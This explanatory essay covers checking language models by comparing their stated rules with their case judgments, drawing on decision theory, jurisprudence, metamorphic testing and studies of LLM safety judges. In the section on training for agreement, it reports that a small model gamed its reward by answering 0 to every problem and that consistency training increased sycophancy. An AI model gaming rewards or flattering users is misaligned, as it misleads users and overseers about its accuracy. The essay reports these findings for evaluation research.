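In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments on both sides of this question and found that many continued to break the axiom. Their study had only 29 participants, who made hypothetical choices. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse confirmed the result in 2024 and 2025 with larger samples and real payments.

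Herweg and colleagues also changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design to make reasons for breaking an axiom easier to see. They removed the opposite rules, which might have made the axioms look more sensible by comparison. They showed what each lottery would pay in the same circumstances, as in this example from the study.

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
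| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but lottery 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and lottery 2 only a 38% chance. An axiom called first-order stochastic dominance therefore requires choosing lottery 1. But someone who chooses lottery 1 has a 20% chance of getting nothing when lottery 2 would have paid €30, and may want to avoid that regret.

The main analysis covered 237 people and four axioms. Again, endorsing an axiom did not predict whether people followed it. They broke 41% of the axioms they had endorsed and 39% of those they had not. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the axiom, and intentional if the person kept breaking the axiom and ended up rejecting it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional.

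Much of the difference from the earlier study comes from which participants each study counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck analysed only people who had first selected the axiom, whereas Herweg and colleagues also included people who had rejected it from the start. When Herweg and colleagues excluded those people, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. The narrower group is the better comparison for a model that contradicts its stated rule, since people who never accepted a rule don't contradict themselves by breaking it.

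How the researchers displayed the lotteries also mattered. Another 112 people saw only each lottery's possible payments and the chance of each, listed in order, and none broke the dominance axiom. This could be because the better lottery was now obvious, or because nothing reminded them of possible regret.

### Principles first, cases first, or both

These experiments show only what people do when a rule and a choice conflict. Philosophers have proposed several answers to what they should do. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman argued that we justify general rules of inference and particular inferences by adjusting each to fit the other. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we aren't willing to change.

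John Rawls applied this method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its result *reflective equilibrium*. He counted only the judgments people make with confidence and in good conditions, for instance when they are calm and have nothing to gain from the answer.

Peter Singer objected in 1974 that many of our judgments about particular cases may come from outdated religious beliefs, self-interest or mere custom. If so, a moral theory shouldn't have to fit them. Singer would rather start from general principles that seem true on reflection and accept what they imply, even when it is surprising. Yet one of Singer's best-known arguments starts from the judgment that you ought to save a child you see drowning in a shallow pond, even though it will ruin your clothes. Singer uses this judgment about a particular case to support a demanding principle about helping people in distant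 countries.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives more weight to cases. In his account, judges mostly reason by analogy, comparing a new case with earlier ones, and they can agree on an outcome without agreeing on the principle behind it. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, contrasts this with Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should interpret the law in light of its underlying principles. Caputo also notes that several rules may fit the earlier cases equally well, in which case a judge must choose between them on other grounds, such as justice or policy.

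### Questions with a true answer

Mutual adjustment is also useful for questions of fact, but only as a way to find errors. In ethics, someone might hold that principles and judgments are justified because they fit together, but whether 5,274 is divisible by 9 does not depend on how well a model's answers fit together. A model could make its answers consistent by giving up a correct case judgment to match a wrong rule. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent but not more accurate.

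Singer's argument applies well to models because it concerns where a judgment comes from. If a model's case judgments tend to follow what is believable, as the experiments on belief bias found, that is a good reason to doubt them when logic and belief conflict. But the same argument can count against a rule, since a model may repeat a false generalisation simply because it was common in the training text.

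Sunstein's emphasis on cases is most useful when somebody can check the case without relying on the rule. A single confirmed exception refutes a strict rule, however many books contain it. Even then, the mistake may lie in an assumption used to apply the rule to the case. In the 19th century, Uranus did not move as Newton's law of gravity seemed to predict. The law and the observations were both good enough, but astronomers had left out Neptune, which had not yet been discovered. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so astronomers looked for another hidden planet. There was none, and the orbit was explained only when Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's.

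When a model revises a factual answer, somebody still has to check whether the new answer is true. Nielsen and Rehbeck could reasonably treat a revised choice as a better guide to what a person wants, because people have an authority over their own preferences that models don't have over facts.

### Judges who depart from the law

Legal decisions lie between preferences and plain facts, because a judge who departs from a rule may have made a mistake or may have exercised judgment. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. A driver had injured a passenger, and the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas limited part of the damages to $250,000, while Nebraska allowed the full $750,000.

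Half of the versions were set in a Wyoming court, which had to follow a strict rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others were set in South Dakota, which uses a flexible standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to be the state where both people lived.

GPT-5 gave the expected answer every time, as did Gemini 3 Pro in a further test. The judges gave it only 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They did not favour the more sympathetic person either.

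Posner and Saran warn against treating every departure as an error. South Dakota's standard allows some discretion, and judges may have used it to reach an answer the researchers didn't expect. Some legal theorists have also long argued that judges sometimes depart from the formal law for good reasons. But discretion is a poor explanation for departures from Wyoming's rule, which leaves little room for it.

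In an earlier pair of experiments based on a war-crimes case, judges were more likely than law students to side with a sympathetic defendant and less likely to follow precedent. When Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-4o, it behaved more like the students. If people departed from precedent only because they lacked skill, we would expect the students to do it more often than the judges. So the judges may have been using judgment that the students had not yet acquired, although the judges may also just have been less careful.

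In both studies, the models received the relevant law along with the case. The results therefore show that models can apply a legal rule they are given, but not that their case judgments would match a rule they stated from memory.

### Showing a model its own contradiction

The obvious next experiment is to show a model its stated rule beside the conflicting case judgment and record which one it changes, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with people. None of the studies described so far does this, but a few come close.

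When Saxena and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B its own earlier answer about what a character knew, it predicted the character's behaviour much better, but that earlier answer was nearly always right. In forecasting, reconciling contradictory answers sometimes made them slightly less accurate. Removing a contradiction can therefore make answers more or less accurate, depending on which answers change.

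The older models that Leidinger and colleagues tested often changed a correct answer after an irrelevant remark. An experiment on contradictions would therefore need pairs of answers that don't conflict, to measure how often a model changes its answer only because it was asked again. It would also need pairs in which the stated rule is wrong. If the model changed its case judgments to fit wrong rules as often as correct ones, it would be deferring to rules in general, as some of the online participants seem to have done.

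### When to favour the rule, the case or neither

The stated rule is usually the better choice when it is strict and appears in many textbooks, and when the conflicting case judgment is what someone judging by plausibility alone would say. The older models in the potemkin study, for example, were much better at defining well-known concepts than at classifying examples of them.

The effect of plausibility can be large enough to reverse the choice. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it misjudged about 36% of arguments where logic and belief conflicted and about 1% of those where they agreed. Suppose the rule-implied verdict is wrong on 5% of both kinds, and the errors are independent. If the rule and the case judgment then disagree about an argument where logic and belief conflict, the chance that the case judgment is wrong is

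$$\frac{0.36 - 0.05 \times 0.36}{0.36 + 0.05 - 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.36} \approx 91\%.$$

For an argument where logic and belief agree, the same calculation gives about 16%. So the rule is more likely to be right for the first argument and the case judgment for the second, even though the model and its rule are the same in both.

A rule that a model works out from a few examples deserves less trust than a textbook rule, because it may fit those examples and still fail on new ones, as some of o3's rules did on the ConceptARC puzzles. Rules a model states about its own behavior deserve even less trust, since Blandfort and Pawar found almost no correlation between how models predicted they would behave and how they did.

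The model's case judgment is a better choice than its stated rule when someone can check the case directly. If a calculator shows that a number is divisible by 9, any rule that implies otherwise must be wrong. Strictly, this is a reason to trust the calculator rather than the model's judgment, but it still settles the conflict.

The case judgment also deserves more weight if the rule is a default, such as "birds fly", and the case has a feature that makes it an exception, as penguins do. Without such a feature, the default is still evidence about the case. If a model's stated rule is that birds fly but its case judgment is that robins don't, the judgment about robins is almost certainly wrong.

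Sometimes neither answer is safe to trust, because both may come from the same mistaken source. Suppose a model has learned an outdated guideline that recommends 10 mg of a medicine per kilogram of body weight. For a child who weighs 20 kg, the rule implies 200 mg, but the model recommends 250 mg. If the current guideline is 5 mg per kilogram, the correct dose is 100 mg, and both answers are dangerously high.

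Even with a yes-or-no question, there may be no good reason to prefer either answer. Asking the same model again, or a different one, helps less than it seems to, because the answers tend to share the same errors. For the medicine, the sensible step is to look up the current guideline.

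## Building and judging an evaluation from rule and case pairs

A program that squares numbers should give the same result for 17.3 and −17.3, and a tester can check this without knowing what the result should be. In 1998, T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed testing software with relations like this one, a method they called *metamorphic testing*. As Terragni explains in *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a tester can write a relation once and apply it to millions of inputs without labelling any of them.

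If $f$ is the program, a metamorphic relation has the form

$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_o(f(x_1), f(x_2)).$$

If two inputs are related by $R_i$, their outputs should be related by $R_o$. When squaring numbers, for example, $R_i$ is that one input is the negative of the other, and $R_o$ is that the outputs are equal. In a rule and case pair, one input is a request for a rule and the other is a question about a case the rule covers. $R_o$ here is that the case judgment matches the verdict the rule implies.

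Relations between pieces of text are harder to check than relations between numbers, so they produce false alarms. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) applied 36 relations, such as that a paraphrase should get the same answer, to three models, now outdated, in about 560,000 tests. The models broke the relations in 18% of tests. The researchers examined more than 900 of these failures by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was changing the input too much or too little, such as misspelling "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile.

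### Checking models that are better than their examiners

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used the same idea where no person could supply the right answers. One system they tested was Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any human. Even a beginner who can't evaluate a difficult position knows that, with no pawns and no castling, its value stays the same when the board is rotated or mirrored. Leela scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Across 200,000 such positions, its scores for the original and the rotated or mirrored versions differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. A search for positions that Leela scores inconsistently found up to nine times more large differences than random sampling.

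Fluri and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5-turbo 1,560 criminal records and asked whether each suspect should get bail. In 78 cases, the model denied bail but granted it when the researchers made the record worse. These cases may have no agreed answer, but the two decisions in each can't both be right.

Their forecasting tests were an early sign that improving results on one check can worsen results on another. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but they were off by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of questions. Telling the model to consider the opposite question as well reduced this to 2.9%, but large differences between its answers to paraphrased questions became more common, rising from 12.5% to 17.3%.

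Paleka and colleagues later put the forecasting checks on a common scale by calculating how much a gambler could win for certain from a model's inconsistent odds. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone can bet against both and profit whatever happens. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied these checks to an 8-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward) on forecasting. Most violations became smaller, but the model's forecasts for an event and its opposite became less consistent in some cases.

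### Models that judge by written rules

Companies also use language models to judge whether an answer or an AI agent's actions break a written policy. Studies of these judges supply the policy in the prompt, so they don't test rules that a model states itself, but they show how easily verdicts on a case can conflict.

Liao and colleagues found that when verdicts on single rules conflicted with verdicts on the full set of 57, models almost always found fewer breaches with the full set. The conflict rate was 10 to 30% with two rules and rose as rules were added. Some of that rise is arithmetic, because a reported breach of any one rule counts as a breach of the set. A judge that wrongly reports a breach of a single rule 1% of the time, independently for each rule, would report at least one breach in $1 - 0.99^{57} = 44\%$ of scenarios that break no rules. The full-set verdicts may therefore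 be too lenient, or the separate verdicts too strict, and there is no answer key to show which.

Some of the inconsistency came from the rules. When an automated procedure rewrote them and added explicit priorities, about a fifth of scenarios became consistent and 4% became inconsistent.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions and thresholds. The researchers also repeated the original prompt to measure how often verdicts changed even when the wording didn't. The table shows the changes caused by rewording after subtracting that background rate.

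| Judge | Verdicts changed on identical repeats (%) | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites (points) | Extra changes, exceptions moved to the front (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Without the repeats, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked the most sensitive to wording, even though most of its changes were ordinary variation. The judges did respond to the policy's content. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe".

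In one example, an agent correctly refused an illegal request. A judge given the original policy called the refusal unsafe every time, but called it safe when an irrelevant exception was moved to the front of the policy. Repeating the question would not have revealed this error, but rewording the policy did.

Weng and colleagues still call GPT-5.6-sol fragile, partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases with equivalent policies. That seems too harsh, because the rewrites changed no more of its verdicts than identical repeats did, so random variation could account for all the changes.

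### A protocol

An evaluation should start with strict rules that are precise enough to settle every case, such as definitions, theorems and exact regulations. Default rules need a separate test because their exceptions produce conflicts even where the model has made no error. The evaluation should ask the model for each rule and any conditions on it together, without mentioning a case. Some answers will be too vague to imply a verdict. The evaluation should exclude these from the disagreement rate but report how many there were, because otherwise a model could improve its score by being vague. Mancoridis and Hitzig similarly exclude questions that fail a prerequisite, record them and don't replace them with easier ones.

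The evaluator should write the cases before looking at the model's rules, so that the rules don't influence the choice of cases. The cases should include typical ones, atypical ones, and ones where the correct verdict goes against what people tend to believe.

| Kind of case | Is a rectangle | Is not a rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | A 3 cm by 5 cm shape with four right angles | A triangle |
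| Atypical | A strip 1 mm wide and 10 m long with four right angles | A kite |
| Contradicts belief | A square | A door-shaped figure with corners of 89° and 91° |

Report the disagreement rate separately for each kind of case, because the overall rate depends on the mixture.

The next step is to ask every question several times, each time in a separate context. Suppose a model usually gives the right rule and the right case judgment, but a single attempt at either yields the wrong verdict 10% of the time. One rule answer and one case answer will then conflict $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of the time, even though the model's usual answers agree. Taking the majority of five attempts at each reduces this to 1.7%, if the errors are independent. When Cho and colleagues ran 99,099 failed tests nine more times, only 28% failed on all ten runs, and 38% failed on half or fewer. The repeats only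 establish the model's usual answer, so they don't count as extra pairs.

Half the cases should have "yes" as the correct answer and half "no". If nearly all of them are "yes", a model that always says yes will seem to agree with its rules. Balance doesn't remove the agreement that arises by chance, so correct for it with

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

where $A$ is the observed agreement and $A_0$ the agreement expected by chance. Mancoridis and Hitzig set $A_0$ to one half for yes-or-no questions. It is safer to calculate it from the answers. If a share $p$ of rule-implied verdicts and a share $q$ of case judgments are "yes", then $A_0 = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. When both shares are 50%, an agreement of 90% becomes 0.80. When both are 90%, the same agreement becomes only 0.44.

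Finally, reviewers should judge a random sample of the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the rule. They should record whether the rule was wrong, the case judgment was wrong, someone misapplied the rule, or the case was unclear. If 31 of 50 sampled disagreements contain a real error, the share among all disagreements is probably between about 49% and 75%. Reviewers should also check a sample of agreements, because the rule and the case judgment can share the same error.

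### How precise the rate is

Suppose an evaluation has 50 rules with 10 cases each, and 10% of the 500 pairs disagree. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{500}} = 1.3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Pairs that share a rule are not independent, because one wrong rule can conflict with several correct case judgments. With $k$ cases per rule and a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes under the same rule, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (k-1)\rho$. For $k = 10$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the factor is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$, which raises the standard error from 1.3 to about 2.6 points. The 500 pairs then give about as much precision as 135 independent ones, and the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 15%.

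Adding rules helps much more than adding cases.

| Rules | Cases per rule | Pairs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.3 |

The last design gives the most precise overall rate, but it can't show whether the model misjudges atypical cases of a particular rule. For most purposes, four or six cases per rule, across a larger number of rules, is a sensible compromise.

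### What the score would have to beat

A disagreement rate could be precise and still be useless for finding errors. Comparing case judgments with the stated rule is only worth doing if it finds more errors than resampling or asking the model how confident it is, using the same amount of compute.

Resampling is sometimes a weak baseline. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that agreement among a few samples did not predict which hard science problems small models would answer more accurately by voting. Training can also make a model's answers more uniform. In one test in *The Alignment Tax* (2026), all the sampled answers had the same meaning on 79% of questions, so resampling had no disagreement to measure on those questions.

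The missing labelled study, with a correct answer for every case and wrong rules kept in, would need several hundred rules. Each model would state every rule and judge every case five times. With 10 cases per rule, that takes 5 calls for the rule and 50 for the cases, plus 10 for a model to derive the verdicts from the rule. For a fair comparison, resampling should also get 65 calls per rule, or six or seven samples per case.

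The analysis should treat one model at a time and compare questions of equal difficulty. One way is to fit

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{1-P(\text{wrong})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 V + \beta_3 S + \beta_4 H,$$

where $D$ is 1 if the case judgment conflicts with the rule and 0 otherwise, $V$ is the variation among repeated case judgments, $S$ is the model's stated confidence, and $H$ is the share of other models that get the case wrong. If $\beta_1$ is clearly positive, conflicts carry information that the cheaper signals lack. The standard errors must allow for cases that share a rule.

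Published data from metamorphic testing show why difficulty matters. Cho and colleagues had correct answers for their original questions, so we can calculate how often the model's original answer was wrong when a test failed and when it passed. The figures below are approximate because they come from rounded results.

| Task | Original answer wrong, test failed (%) | Original answer wrong, test passed (%) |
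|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 32 | 28 |
| Answering questions about a text | 25 | 24 |
| Naming the relation between two things | 88 | 86 |
| Judging how positive a text is | 19 | 18 |
| All tasks together | 40 | 31 |

Within each task, failing a test barely predicts whether the original answer was wrong. Failure seems to be a useful warning when the tasks are combined, mostly because models often failed the tests in the third task, and most of the answers marked as wrong also came from that task. Many of the real faults were probably in the answers to the altered questions, which often contained deliberate typos.

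The study should also count how many errors a reviewer would find by checking only the 10% of case judgments that each method ranks as most doubtful. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 altered versions of 800 finance questions, for example with the answer options reordered or irrelevant text added. The least consistent 10% of results contained 40% of the errors, which is a figure to aim for.

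Marking the verdicts implied by the model's rules, as well as its case judgments, would show which of the two is usually wrong when they disagree, and whether this differs between typical cases and cases that contradict belief.

### Choosing answers for human review

This is the most promising use, because a false alarm wastes only a reviewer's time. The method only has to give reviewers a better list to check than they would get otherwise. It doesn't have to find every error or show which answer is wrong.

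In the finance study, 34% of the low-consistency results were wrong, compared with 6% of the others. Mehta found a similar pattern in agents, where GPT-5 was right 90.2% of the time on the 48% of questions where five runs all agreed. Both studies repeated the same question in the same or a slightly different form. Comparing stated rules with case judgments might find errors better or worse than this does. Until somebody runs the labelled study, it is reasonable to add rule conflicts to a review list that already uses resampling.

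A team could also rerun the same pairs whenever it changes a model or a prompt, as Terragni recommends for metamorphic tests in general. A sudden rise in the disagreement rate is a good reason to look for a fault, even if the rate is hard to interpret.

### Comparing models

Disagreement rates are a poor basis for choosing between models. In one study, more consistent models reproduced more clinical mistakes, while in another, more consistent forecasters were more accurate. Even within forecasting, the result depends on the check and the questions. Paleka and colleagues found that larger violations of the rule about an event and its opposite correlated with worse forecasts on questions from forecasting websites (0.60), but with better forecasts on questions written from news articles (−0.36). Their combined measures did better, correlating with forecasting error at 0.49 to 0.85, compared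 with 0.38 and 0.55 for the models' error rates on MMLU exam questions.

Rankings can also change with the material. Of the four smaller judges that Weng and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by equivalent rewording under the first policy and the most affected under the second. Sampling error also makes rankings less reliable. With 50 rules, 10 cases each and the same correlation as before, disagreement rates of 10 and 15% differ by only about 1.2 standard errors if the two results are independent. Giving both models the same rules would make the comparison more precise, but it would still compare only their consistency.

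### Training for agreement

Training a model until its rules and case judgments agree can remove the disagreements that reveal errors without removing the errors. In the earlier worked example, the rule-implied verdicts are wrong on 5% of pairs, the case judgments are wrong on 25%, and the two disagree on 27.5%. Training could bring disagreement to zero by making the case judgments follow the rules, which would leave both answers wrong on 5% of pairs, or by making the rules fit the case judgments, which would leave both wrong on 25%. Someone without an answer key would see the same perfect score either way and could no longer use disagreements to find the remaining errors.

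Something similar happens when researchers reward a model for giving the answer most common among its own samples. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this pushes the probability of that answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement among a Qwen model's samples rose quickly to its ceiling during training on competition mathematics, without a matching gain in accuracy.

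*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a small model learned to answer 0 on every attempt at different science problems and earned the full reward for it. In two published examples, one about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel, the model's working contains the correct answer, but its final answer is 0.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that training of this kind can improve a model at first and then make it collapse. The effects on behaviour also vary. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), training for consistency tended to increase sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

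Liao and colleagues trained a Gemma model to make its verdicts on the full set of rules match its earlier verdicts on single rules. Conflicts on new scenarios fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The model changed 36.4% of its full-set verdicts and only 3.7% of its single-rule verdicts, so the training worked as intended. It is unknown whether the model became a better judge. If the single-rule verdicts were too strict, the training made the full-set verdicts too strict as well. The researchers say that training the single-rule verdicts to match the full-set verdicts would be equally valid.

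Where correct answers exist, it is safer to train on those and keep the rule and case pairs for testing. Anyone who does train on the pairs needs new rules for the test and a graded sample of answers. Paleka and colleagues also suggest having another model keep generating checks that the trained model is likely to fail.

### Certifying knowledge

A low disagreement rate doesn't prove that a model knows a subject. In the finance study, 60% of all wrong answers were in the high-consistency group, and in 78% of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the threshold from its loosest setting to perfect consistency, the share of all results that were consistent and wrong fell only from 7% to 5%.

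A simpler example comes from *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), which showed models eye charts where every symbol pointed the same way. A model that reads the chart correctly should report a single direction. Gemini's fast mode did so on 96% of charts, but it was the least accurate of the settings tested because it often reported the wrong direction.

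Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative-Evaluative Agreement*, call agreement a necessary but not sufficient condition for trusting a model that writes and marks student work. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write code at a given skill level and then score it. The scores matched the intended levels well for skills with an obvious sign in the code, such as raising an error, and hardly at all for abstract design skills. A poor match is a good reason not to use the scores. Language models repeat many of their errors, so it is hard to rely on Lee and colleagues' further argument that the same misconception is unlikely to affect both writing and marking.

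Certification therefore requires someone to check answers, including those where the rule and the case judgment agree. If a person checks 300 randomly chosen agreeing case judgments and finds no errors, the error rate among such judgments is probably below 1%, since a higher rate would produce at least one error in more than 95% of samples that size. With only 30 judgments, the limit is about 10%.
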